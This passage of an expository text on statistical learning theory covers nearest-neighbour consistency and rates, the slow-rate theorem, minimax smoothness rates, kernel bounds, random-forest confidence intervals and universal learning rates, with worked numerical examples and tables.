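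In a large sample, the nearest example to x is very close to x, and its label is an independent draw with almost the same probabilities. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule errs when the two labels differ. This has probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η, which equals 2r(1 − r), so the limiting risk is

E[2r(X)(1 − r(X))] ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The inequality holds because the average of r² is at least the square of the average of r. In the interval example, the less likely label has probability 0.1 at every input, so the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If instead the labels were coin flips on 20% of the inputs and certain on the rest, R* and the limit would both be 0.10, because every rule is wrong half the time on a coin flip. The limit is always between R* and 2R*.

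Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published this result in 1967. They assumed that η is continuous at every input that has zero probability by itself (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014, *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*). Devroye (1981) extended the result to all distributions in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

Taking a vote among more neighbours lowers the limiting error. Devroye (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, bounded this error for every fixed odd number of neighbours k ≥ 5. For any distribution, it is at most 1.73R* for k = 5, 1.09R* for k = 25 and 1.04R* for k = 101.

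### Universal consistency

The risk can reach R* itself only if k grows with the sample. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the risk of the k-nearest-neighbour rule converges to R* for every distribution of d real-valued inputs, provided that k → ∞ and k/n → 0, as with k = √n. Growing k averages out the noise in the labels, and k/n → 0 keeps the neighbours close. According to the preface of *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, the existence of rules that converge for all distributions came as a shock to the field.

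Stone's theorem covers any learner that predicts with a weighted average of the observed outcomes. Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026), in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*, state three conditions on the weights:

1. The total weight on examples farther away than any fixed distance goes to zero.
2. The largest single weight goes to zero.
3. If we draw a new input and then one of the examples used for its prediction, with probability equal to its weight, no region contains that example with more than C times the region's own probability, for some constant C.

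For nearest neighbours, the first condition holds when k/n → 0, and the second holds when k → ∞ because each weight is 1/k. The third condition prevents a few examples from influencing a large share of predictions. On a line it holds with C = 2, because an example can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k others on each side. In d dimensions, narrow cones around the example replace the two sides, and C is the number of cones needed to cover all directions.

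The cone argument fails for inputs with infinitely many coordinates, such as whole curves. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (Pestov, 2025) completed the description of the spaces where the rule is still universally consistent. Roughly, the space must be a countable union of pieces in which small balls overlap only to a bounded depth whenever no ball contains another's centre. These are also exactly the spaces where Cover and Hart's factor of two holds for every distribution. Consistency can also depend on the choice of metric. Pestov shows that the real line has a metric under which the rule fails, even though points that are close under it are also close in the usual sense, and vice versa.

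Predicting a number with no upper limit is harder than predicting a label. Györfi and colleagues show this with a "porcupine", infinitely many spines joined at a common root, each a copy of the interval from 0 to 1. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is universally consistent there. But examples near the root are neighbours of inputs on many other spines, and the paper gives a noiseless outcome, with all its moments finite, that grows so quickly towards the root that the mean squared error diverges. These failures come from the nearest-neighbour rule, not the spaces. Another rule, OptiNet, is universally consistent for classification in every separable metric space, and nearly all spaces used in practice are separable.

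### No rate holds for every distribution

Universal consistency guarantees that the excess risk goes to zero but gives no rate. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no learner has a convergence rate that holds for every distribution. For any learner, any sequence εₙ that tends to zero, however slowly, and any R* between 0 and 1/2, there is a single distribution with best risk R* under which the learner's risk exceeds R* + εₙ for infinitely many n.

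The noiseless case shows why. Let the inputs be whole numbers whose probabilities fall off so slowly that, for every large n, the numbers missing from the sample have total probability of at least 4εₙ on average. Let a coin flip fix each number's label beforehand. Averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of the missing probability wrong at every n. If its risk eventually stayed below a quarter of the average missing probability for every labelling, the average over labellings would fall to a quarter or less. So some labelling keeps the risk above εₙ at infinitely many sample sizes.

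The sequence can shrink extremely slowly: 0.1/ln ln n is 0.033 at a billion examples and still 0.018 at 10¹⁰⁰. The same distribution is bad for every n, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that this differs from minimax lower bounds, which, like the no-free-lunch theorem, allow the bad distribution to change with n. The inputs in the example are whole numbers, so high dimension is not the cause. Psaltis et al. (1994), in *On the Finite Sample Performance of the Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, also note that convergence can be arbitrarily slow in one dimension when the distribution need not be smooth.

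The theorem is consistent with the d/n rates of parametric models because those rates are for excess risk over the best predictor in the model, and a model with a fixed number of parameters usually cannot reach R*. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, use the set of all classifiers as their example of a class that is learnable on every distribution but has no guaranteed rate.

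### What smoothness buys

Getting a rate requires an assumption about the distribution, usually that nearby inputs have similar outcomes. For regression with squared error, let f(x) be the average outcome at x, and suppose |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|, so the slope never exceeds L. We call this smoothness s = 1. Smoothness s = 2 means that the partial derivatives of f satisfy the same kind of condition, and so on.

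The k-nearest-neighbour estimate of f(x) is the average outcome among the k examples closest to x. Its excess risk is the sum of a variance and a squared bias. The variance is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each outcome, and the bias arises because the neighbours are not exactly at x.

Take two inputs, uniformly distributed on the unit square. A disc of radius ρ around x covers at least ρ²/2 of the square, as long as ρ is no larger than the distance to the farthest corner. The disc that reaches the k-th neighbour covers k/(n + 1) of the square on average, so the mean squared distance to that neighbour is at most 2k/(n + 1). Applying Györfi and colleagues' bound then gives

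average excess risk ≤ σ²/k + 2L²k/(n + 1)

With σ = L = 1 and n = 10,000, the best choice is k = 71, and the bound is 0.028. The bound is uniform because it holds at every n for every function with slope at most L, but it limits the average excess risk rather than holding with a stated confidence.

With d inputs, the squared bias is of order L²(k/n)^(2/d). The squared bias and the variance balance when k is of order n^(2/(d+2)), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−2/(d+2)).

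No learner can improve on this rate over the whole set of functions with slope at most L. Divide the unit cube into small cubes of side w, and give f a bump in each, of height about w^s, that points up or down according to a coin flip. About nw^d examples fall in each cube, so noise hides any bump whose height is below about 1/√(nw^d). The largest bumps that stay hidden have w = n^(−1/(2s+d)). A learner can only guess their directions, and its squared error is of order w^(2s). The minimax rate for smoothness s is therefore

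n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Averages over neighbours cannot exploit much smoothness, but learners that fit a polynomial to the nearby examples attain this rate for larger s.

| Smoothness s | Inputs d | Excess risk | Data needed to halve it | At n = 10,000, before constants | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 0.010 | 0.001 |
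| 1 | 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times | 0.072 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 100 | n^(−1/51) | 2 × 10¹⁵ times | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Parametric model | any fixed number | 1/n | 2 times | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Nearest-neighbour methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality. With ten uniform inputs and a million examples, a cube must span about 40% of the range of every input to contain 100 examples on average, so a point's nearest neighbours are not close to it.

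If the inputs lie close to a curve or surface, nearest neighbours behave as though d were its dimension rather than the number of columns in the data. *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018) notes that results of this kind extend to metric spaces of doubling dimension d, which roughly means that 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball.

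Some non-parametric estimates keep the 1/n rate, because every example contributes to them. *Why Nonparametric Statistics?* compares two estimates of the probability that X ≤ x: the fraction of the sample below x, and the probability given by a fitted exponential distribution. At x = 1, when the data are exponential with mean 1, the fraction has a mean squared error of 0.23/n and the fitted model about 0.14/n. If the data instead come from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 2, the fraction's error is 0.19/n, but the fitted probability tends to 0.39 when the true one is 0.26. At n = 100, the model's mean squared error is then about nine times the fraction's, and more data does not close the gap.

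### A finite-sample bound for nearest neighbours

The slow-rate theorem rules out a distribution-free rate, but a bound can still hold at every n if its value is allowed to depend on the distribution. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove one for classification. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

Pr( k-nearest-neighbour and best rule disagree on X ) ≤ δ + Pr( X is in the effective boundary )

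Let Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/k), and let p be slightly larger than k/n. An input x is outside the effective boundary if the average of η over every ball around x with probability up to p is at least Δ away from 1/2, on the same side as η(x). For such an x, the rule can disagree with the Bayes classifier only if the k neighbours spread beyond the ball of probability p, or if their average label differs by more than Δ from the average of η over the ball that contains them. A bound on binomial counts makes the first event unlikely, and Hoeffding's inequality makes the second unlikely.

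In the earlier example, X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is 1 with probability x. With n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, Δ is 0.073 and the effective boundary runs from 0.427 to 0.573, so the two rules disagree on at most 15.6% of inputs. Disagreements inside the boundary add little to the error rate, because the two labels are almost equally likely there. The same argument bounds the excess risk by 2Δ² + δ, or 2.1 percentage points. The bound is valid at n = 10,000, but an engineer could not have calculated it without knowing η.

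To get a guarantee from the bound, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta assume that η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most L times the α-th power of the probability of the ball centred at x that reaches x′. Measuring distance by probability suits nearest neighbours, which lie farther away where data are sparse. If X has a density bounded away from zero, smoothness s (up to 1) in the usual sense corresponds to α = s/d. The paper also assumes that η is within t of 1/2 with probability at most Ct^β. Under these assumptions, the average excess risk is of order n^(−s(1+β)/(2s+d)), which matches the best possible rate. When s, d and β are all 1, this is n^(−2/3), the same rate as choosing a threshold by minimising training errors.

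If η is never within some fixed distance of 1/2, the probability of disagreement falls exponentially in n, but the curse of dimensionality remains in the constant. If L = 2 and η is always at most 10% or at least 90%, the exponential bound falls below 100% at about 350 examples for α = 1, but only at about 350 billion for α = 0.1, the value for ten inputs and s = 1. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) obtains almost exponential rates from a different margin condition.

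### Kernel methods: limiting the norm instead of the number of parameters

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with f(x) = Σ aᵢK(xᵢ, x), which has one coefficient per example, so its complexity grows with the sample. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²), it can fit any labelling of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

PAC theory gets around this by limiting the norm of f, defined by ‖f‖² = ΣΣ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). Functions that change sharply have a large norm. Let the labels be y = ±1 and let the sign of f(x) be the predicted label. Instead of counting errors, use a loss that is 1 when yf(x) ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at yf(x) = 1, and stays 0 beyond that. This loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss. If K(x, x) ≤ 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with norm at most B satisfies

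R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The middle term measures how well functions in this ball can match noise. For random signs uᵢ = ±1, the largest value of (1/n) Σ uᵢf(xᵢ) over the ball is B times the norm of (1/n) Σ uᵢK(xᵢ, ·). The cross terms in the squared norm average to zero, leaving n terms of at most 1/n² each, so the norm is typically no more than 1/√n. With B = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.21. With a million examples, it is 0.021.

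The number of inputs, d, does not appear explicitly in the bound but affects it through B. A kernel whose norm measures the size of the s-th derivatives exists only for s > d/2, so with ten inputs the ball contains only functions with more than five derivatives. Approximating a rougher function more and more closely requires functions whose norms grow without limit. The two theories agree at the boundary s = d/2, where the minimax rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is exactly 1/√n.

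For smoother functions, the 1/√n bound is loose under squared error. van der Laan derives the faster rates by comparing sampling noise with excess risk, as in the earlier argument for the d/n rate. Among functions within distance r of the best one, the noise is about r^(1−d/(2s))/√n, and the excess risk at distance r is about r². The two are equal when r² is about n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the same rate as before.

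### Structural risk minimisation

An analyst seldom knows in advance what norm B or tree size a problem needs. Structural risk minimisation, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, arranges the predictors in a sequence of increasingly large classes and divides the failure probability δ among the classes. It then picks the predictor that minimises the sum of empirical risk and its class's penalty.

Decision trees with ten yes/no inputs give a concrete case. A tree with m leaves has m − 1 splits, each on one of ten inputs. There are at most 4^(m−1) tree shapes and 2^m ways to label the leaves, so there are at most 40^(m−1) × 2^m such trees. Give the class of trees with m leaves a failure probability of δ/2^m, so that the total over all m is at most δ. The finite-class bound then holds for all trees of all sizes at once, with penalty

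√( (m ln 4 + (m − 1) ln 40 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

| Leaves | Errors on the sample | Penalty at n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 2.4% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 12% | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| 64 | 7% | 12.8% | 19.8% |

Structural risk minimisation chooses the tree with eight leaves and guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6%, without the analyst fixing the size beforehand. A similar argument shows that the learner's risk is at most the minimum, over all sizes, of the best risk at that size plus a multiple of the penalty. If large enough trees can come arbitrarily close to R*, the learner is consistent. The argument gives no convergence rate, however, because we don't know how fast the best risk falls as the trees grow.

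The nearest-neighbour rule has no nested classes, but an analyst can choose k with held-out data. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, proves distribution-free bounds for using a separate test sequence to select from a large family of rules, including nearest neighbours, kernels and trees. In the simplest case, the analyst builds 100 rules from one half of the data, each with a different k, and picks the one with the fewest errors on 5,000 other examples. As in the earlier choice among 1,000 fixed classifiers, the guarantee holds for any distribution. With probability 95%, the chosen rule's risk is within 5.8 percentage points of the lowest risk among the 100.

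### Confidence intervals and undersmoothing

The prediction at a fixed input again has a normal limit. The k-nearest-neighbour estimate of f(x) averages k outcomes, so the central limit theorem applies if k grows with n, and the standard error is about σ/√k. But the limit is centred on the average of f over the neighbours, which differs from f(x) by the bias.

The k that minimises the squared error makes the bias as large as the standard error, to within a constant factor. If the two are equal, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors covers f(x) only 83% of the time, and more data does not improve the coverage because both shrink at the same rate.

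The standard remedy is undersmoothing, or choosing a smaller k than is best for prediction. This increases the standard error and widens the interval, and the bias becomes negligible by comparison. With one input and s = 1, the best k is of order n^(2/3). Suppose σ = 1, the bias is k/n and n is a million. Then k = n^(2/3) = 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.010 and a bias of 0.010. Choosing k = n^0.6 ≈ 4,000 gives a standard error of 0.016 and a bias of 0.004, so coverage rises to 94% and the interval is 58% wider.

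Under this choice, the ratio of bias to standard error falls only like n^(−0.1). If f is four times as steep as assumed, coverage at a million examples is back to 83%. An analyst who knows a limit L on the slope can widen the interval by the largest possible bias and obtain coverage for every function within that limit. Without a limit, f could have a spike at x too narrow for any example to fall into, and no interval of useful length can allow for that.

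### Random forests

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random subset of the data. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, compare it to a nearest-neighbour method that learns which inputs matter. The examples that share a leaf with x act as its neighbours, and a leaf can be narrow along inputs where f changes quickly and wide along the others.

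They proved that the forest's prediction at a fixed x, minus f(x) and divided by its standard error, converges to a standard normal variable. The theorem requires several conditions:

- Each tree is "honest": it uses the outcome of an example either to place its splits or to compute the averages in its leaves, but not both.
- Every split leaves at least a fraction α of the examples on each side, with α at most 0.2, and every input has some minimum chance of being chosen for a split.
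- The average outcome and the average squared outcome are Lipschitz functions of the inputs, and the inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero.
- The subsample size is of order n^β, where β lies between a threshold and 1.

The last condition is a form of undersmoothing. Larger subsamples reduce bias by making the leaves smaller, but they also make the trees overlap more, which raises the variance. For subsamples of size s, the variance is of order s/n. An earlier theorem by Mentch and Hooker required s to grow more slowly than √n. Wager and Athey give a two-dimensional example in which this requirement leads to a normal limit centred on the wrong value, because the squared bias is of order 1/s. At n = 10,000 and s = 40, ignoring constants, the bias is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.063, so a 95% interval would cover the true value about 29% of the time.

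With eight inputs, β must exceed 0.983 even under the most favourable settings allowed. The standard error then shrinks no faster than n^(−0.0085), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it would take more than 10³⁵ times as much data. This rate comes from the proof's worst-case bound on the bias, and forests often do much better. Wager and Athey think the threshold could be lower when few inputs matter.

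The simulations compared treated and untreated examples to estimate how a treatment's effect varies with the inputs. In the hardest setting, only two inputs mattered, and the effect rose sharply in one corner of the input space. The simulations used 10,000 examples and intervals with nominal coverage of 95%.

| Inputs | Forest: mean squared error | Forest: coverage | 10 neighbours: error | 10 neighbours: coverage | 100 neighbours: error | 100 neighbours: coverage |
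|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 94% | 0.20 | 93% | 0.02 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.06 | 78% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 73% | 0.29 | 90% | 0.26 | 45% |

With eight inputs, the forest's error is about a tenth of the ten-nearest-neighbour estimator's, but its intervals contain the true value less often, so good prediction does not imply valid intervals. The forest's intervals are narrow enough for its bias to reduce coverage, whereas the ten-neighbour intervals are so wide that bias hardly matters.

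Later work has made the forest theorems more explicit, mostly for simplified forests. In "centred" forests, trees split each cell at its midpoint without looking at the outcomes. *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* (2025) proves a central limit theorem for them, with an exact rate and explicit conditions on subsample size and tree depth. The basic theorem describes how the forest's prediction varies around its average. A second theorem adds an assumption that controls the bias, which gives confidence intervals for f(x). *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests* (2025) treats bands, which are meant to cover f at all inputs at once.

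For more complicated outcomes, *Conditional Distribution Estimation for Functional Responses with Random Forests* (2026) still relies on honest trees and a subsample size of order n^β to justify its intervals. In simulations with binary outcomes, *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) found that intervals had nominal coverage on average, but that coverage was too low at a small minority of test points and too high at others.

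### What the data can check

An analyst cannot confirm from a sample that f is as smooth as assumed, because f may vary between the observed inputs and noise can hide even sizeable bumps. The analyst can, however, reject a proposed limit on the slope as too small if average outcomes in two neighbouring regions differ by more than it allows.

The analyst can, however, estimate the error rate of the finished rule without any smoothness assumption. The simplest way is to use a test set. For nearest neighbours, the deleted estimate avoids setting data aside by predicting each example from the other n − 1 and counting the errors. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates*, proved that for rules based on the k closest examples, the probability that such an estimate is off by more than ε is at most A exp(−Bn). The constants A and B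 depend on ε, the number of inputs and the number of classes, but not on the distribution. The estimate is stable because removing one example can change the prediction only at inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours, and the probability that a new input is one of these is k/n. For rules in which every example votes with a weight that falls with distance, Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, bounded the mean squared difference between the deleted estimate and the true error rate by a constant divided by √n.

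| What a guarantee relies on | Can the analyst check it? |
|---|---|
| Loss between 0 and 1 | Yes, by choosing the loss |
| Independent draws from one distribution | Only from knowledge of how the data were collected, though a sample can reveal some violations |
| k, honest trees, subsample size | Yes, the analyst sets them, but the limit theorems do not give their values at a particular n |
| Norm of a kernel predictor, number of leaves | Yes, by calculation from the fitted predictor |
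| Smoothness s and slope limit L | The data can reject a value that is too optimistic but cannot confirm one |
| How often η is close to 1/2 | Not without assuming smoothness |
| Error rate of the finished rule | Yes, with a test set or, for nearest neighbours, the deleted estimate |
| Distance from the best possible risk R* | Not without further assumptions |

The last row follows from the earlier point that a fixed but irregular labelling looks random when no input appears twice in the sample. R* is zero for such a labelling and 50% for coin-flip labels, so we cannot tell from the sample whether a classifier with a 50% error rate is optimal or 50 percentage points worse than optimal.

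## One distribution at a time or all at once: uniform and universal rates

A PAC bound at n = 1,000 must hold for the distribution that is worst at that sample size, and the worst distribution may be different at n = 10,000. But an engineer who collects more data keeps drawing from the same distribution. Bousquet and colleagues therefore object that PAC theory describes only the upper envelope of the learning curves, where a learning curve is a learner's average risk on one distribution plotted against n. Nobody sees this envelope in practice, because measuring it would mean running the learner on many distributions and keeping only the worst result at each n.

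A class of two classifiers is enough to show the difference between uniform and universal rates. Suppose one rare input has probability p. One classifier always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on the rare input and 0 elsewhere. The learner answers 0 until the rare input appears in the sample, and then copies its label. If that label is 1, the learner's risk is p when a sample of size n lacks the rare input and zero otherwise, so its average risk is p(1 − p)ⁿ.

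| Probability of the rare input | Average risk at n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.0000027 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 | 0.00000043 |
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.00090 | 0.00037 |
| Worst p for each n | 0.035 | 0.0037 | 0.00037 |

For every fixed p, the curve falls exponentially in n. The last row, which takes the worst p at each n, falls only like 0.37/n because that p is about 1/n and so shrinks as the sample grows. The PAC rate of d/n is correct for this class, even though no single distribution in the family has a curve that falls at that rate.

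The same thing happens outside classification. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who sets a price after seeing a sample of what buyers are willing to pay. The standard impossibility results for this problem use distributions with only two possible valuations, and on any one such distribution the seller's lost revenue falls exponentially as the sample grows.

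### Universal learning

Bousquet and colleagues proposed to study the individual curves instead. In their definition, a class is universally learnable at rate g if there is a learner such that

for every realizable P there are constants C and c with E[R(f̂ₙ)] ≤ C g(cn) for all n

In the PAC version, C and c must be chosen before P, so they cannot depend on it. For the rare-input family with g(n) = e⁻ⁿ, the constants are C = p and c = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The inner constant c is needed for exponential rates because no constant factor C can turn e⁻ⁿ into e^(−n/1000).

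Their main theorem is that every class with at least three classifiers either has an optimal universal rate of e⁻ⁿ or 1/n, or requires arbitrarily slow rates. No class has an optimal rate of 1/√n or 1/n², for instance.

ERM achieves the exponential rate on finite classes. Let ε be the smallest positive risk among the M classifiers in a class. ERM returns an imperfect classifier with probability at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. With M = 2²⁰ and n = 5,000, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁶ if ε = 1%, but about 7,000, and so vacuous, if ε = 0.1%. Since ε depends on P, the sample size needed for a useful bound does too.

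Thresholds on the real line have the linear rate, 1/n. In the earlier calculation, the one-sided rule had an average risk of about 1/n on any single continuous distribution, so this rate does not depend on choosing a new worst-case distribution for each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues show that no learner can achieve a rate faster than 1/n on every distribution. The class of all classifiers requires arbitrarily slow rates, by the slow-rate theorem for non-parametric learners.

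### The trees that decide the rate

A game determines which rate a class has. In each round an adversary chooses an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the true label. The adversary may announce any label as long as some classifier in the class is consistent with all the labels so far. An infinite Littlestone tree lets the adversary contradict the learner in every round, forever. Each node of the tree is an input with one branch for label 0 and one for label 1, and the labels along every finite path from the root are consistent with some classifier in the class.

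For thresholds on the real line, the adversary has such a plan. It names 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the label, and can continue forever because the remaining interval always has room for another threshold. For thresholds on the whole numbers, this plan fails. Once the input 50 has label 1, for example, the threshold must be one of the numbers from 1 to 50, so the adversary eventually runs out of choices. It can force any finite number of mistakes chosen in advance, but not infinitely many.

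If a class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the learner has a strategy that makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence, and the class has the exponential rate. The rate does not follow directly from the finite number of mistakes, because the time of the last mistake is random and could have a heavy tail. Bousquet and colleagues therefore run the strategy on separate batches of the sample and combine the results. Suppose a batch of 100 examples produces a perfect classifier with probability 3/4. With 10,000 examples there are 100 batches, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that at least half of them fail is at most e^(−12.5), about 4 in a million. The right batch size depends on P, so the learner has to estimate it from the data.

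The second kind of tree, the VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), separates linear from arbitrarily slow rates. Its nodes hold one input at the first level, two at the second, three at the third and so on, with a branch for every possible labelling of the node's inputs. A class with an infinite VCL tree shatters ever larger sets along every path and requires arbitrarily slow rates. If a class has no infinite VCL tree, then for some k the learner can eventually rule out at least one labelling of every k inputs. From then on the problem behaves like one with VC dimension below k, so the learner achieves a linear rate. A class of VC dimension d has no VCL tree with more than d levels, so its universal rate is never slower than 1/n.

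### Fast on every distribution but not PAC learnable

The reverse does not hold, because a class with infinite VC dimension can still have the exponential rate. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs are divided into blocks, with k inputs in block k. Each classifier answers 1 on some of the inputs in a single block and 0 everywhere else. The class can label any block in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But a single label of 1 identifies the block and leaves finitely many classifiers, so the adversary cannot keep forcing mistakes forever.

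One simple learner for this class answers 1 only on inputs that it has already seen with label 1. If S is the set of inputs whose true label is 1, the learner's average risk is

Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ, summed over the inputs x in S

Since S lies within one block, the sum is finite and falls exponentially. Now let P be uniform on block k, with every label equal to 1, so that the sum is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With 10 inputs in the block, the risk at n = 100 is 0.003%. With 1,000 inputs, it is 90% at n = 100 and 0.005% at n = 10,000. With a million inputs, it is still 99% at n = 10,000. By the no-free-lunch argument, every learner has an average risk of at least 49.5% at that sample size for some labelling of the million-input block. The risk eventually falls exponentially for each distribution, but at every n there are distributions for which it has barely fallen.

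Bousquet and colleagues admit that this class is contrived, but they also give more natural examples. Linear classifiers with positive weights have the exponential rate when the inputs have whole-number coordinates, whereas linear classifiers on real inputs have only the linear rate. Both classes have finite VC dimension.

That distinction needs care in practice because computers store numbers in finitely many bits. Thresholds on 2³² evenly spaced values form a finite class, which has the exponential rate. But if P is uniform over those values, the one-sided rule's risk falls as 1/n until the sample approaches four billion examples. The real line is therefore the better model for any sample an engineer is likely to have.

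### ERM under universal rates

In PAC theory for binary classifiers, ERM works whenever any learner does. Under universal rates, ERM can do worse than other learners. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, assume the worst way of breaking ties among classifiers that fit the sample and find four possible rates in the realizable case: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow.

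Thresholds on the whole numbers show why ERM can be slower than another learner. If every label is 0, some thresholds in the class have error arbitrarily close to 0, but none answers 0 everywhere. ERM must return a threshold above the largest example, and in the worst case it returns the one just above it. It then errs whenever a fresh input exceeds all n examples, which happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1) and close to that for distributions with a long tail. ERM therefore has a linear rate, while a learner allowed to answer 0 everywhere until it sees a 1 has an exponential rate.

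With infinite VC dimension, ERM can do much worse. Take blocks of 2, 4, 8, ... inputs, and let each classifier answer 1 on at least half of one block and 0 everywhere else. Suppose again that all labels are 0, and that the block of 1,024 inputs has total probability 10%. After 2,560 examples, the sample contains about 256 from this block, so most of its inputs are still unseen. ERM can label them all 1, for a risk of at least 5%. Once the sample has covered that block, ERM can choose a classifier that is wrong on a bigger one. If the block of 1,048,576 inputs has total probability 5%, ERM can still have a risk of 2.5% after 5.2 million examples. A better learner achieves an exponential rate on this class.

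With noisy labels, or with no perfect classifier in the class, the rates refer to excess risk. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found the optimal rates for this case, which depend on the same two trees. Finite classes keep the rate e⁻ⁿ. Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have an almost exponential rate, meaning that a learner can attain e^(−r(n)) for any r(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have a rate of o(1/√n), so the excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n on every distribution, but no single faster rate holds for all of them. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that ERM has only three agnostic rates, and which one applies depends only on whether the class and its VC dimension are finite.

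| Class | Best learner, realizable | Worst ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | Worst ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n | almost e⁻ⁿ | o(1/√n) |
| Exactly one whole number labelled 1 | e⁻ⁿ | log(n)/n | almost e⁻ⁿ | o(1/√n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Subsets of one block | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow or worse | almost e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow or worse |
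| All classifiers on the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The first row accounts for the earlier coin example, where the excess error rate eventually fell exponentially once the probability was fixed at 50.5%.

### Letting the constants depend on the inputs only

Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, use an intermediate definition in which the constants may depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on how the labels arise. Their example is an email provider that has a fixed archive of messages and will decide later whether to filter spam, detect phishing or flag urgent mail, using labels from careless users who disagree.

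This relaxation does not improve the rate for excess risk in the usual sense. The rate is still √(d/n), because the hard distributions in the PAC lower bound all spread their inputs uniformly over the same d shattered points and differ only in their labels. The relaxation helps when the provider is content with 1 + λ times the lowest risk in the class. If the best filter misclassifies 1% of messages and λ = 0.1, the target is 1.1%, and the remaining term is of order D/(λn), where D is a combinatorial dimension that can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Mathiasen and colleagues' uniform bound already implies a guarantee of this form with the VC dimension in place of D. To get the smaller D, the provider has to accept a further term that shrinks exponentially but depends on the archive.

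### One learner for both guarantees

ERM is optimal for finite classes in the universal sense but can be far from optimal in the uniform sense. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) ask whether one learner can be optimal in both. They study M fixed predictors of an outcome between 0 and 1, under squared error.

The minimax excess risk here is of order log(M/δ)/n. A learner that returns one of the M predictors cannot achieve this rate, since its excess risk on the hardest distributions is of order √(log(M)/n). Averaging predictors can achieve it, because the risk of an average equals the average of the risks minus the variance among the predictions. But averaging is a disadvantage on a fixed distribution. If every worse predictor has risk at least Δ above that of the best, ERM picks a worse one with probability at most M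 exp(−nΔ²/8), whereas a learner that keeps averaging may never settle on the best.

The example has two predictors. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is an independent fair coin flip, also coded 0 or 1. Predictor A always answers 1/2 and has risk 1/4. Predictor B repeats the input and has risk 1/2. Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator, which is minimax optimal, runs ERM and then searches the mixtures of the predictor ERM selects with each other predictor. A mixture with weight w on B has excess risk w²/4. This function has zero slope at w = 0, so sampling noise gives B a positive weight in about half of all samples, and the average excess risk is exactly 1/(8n).

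Q-aggregation, a method from earlier work, chooses the weights that minimise

½ (empirical risk of the mixture) + ½ (weighted average of the predictors' own empirical risks)

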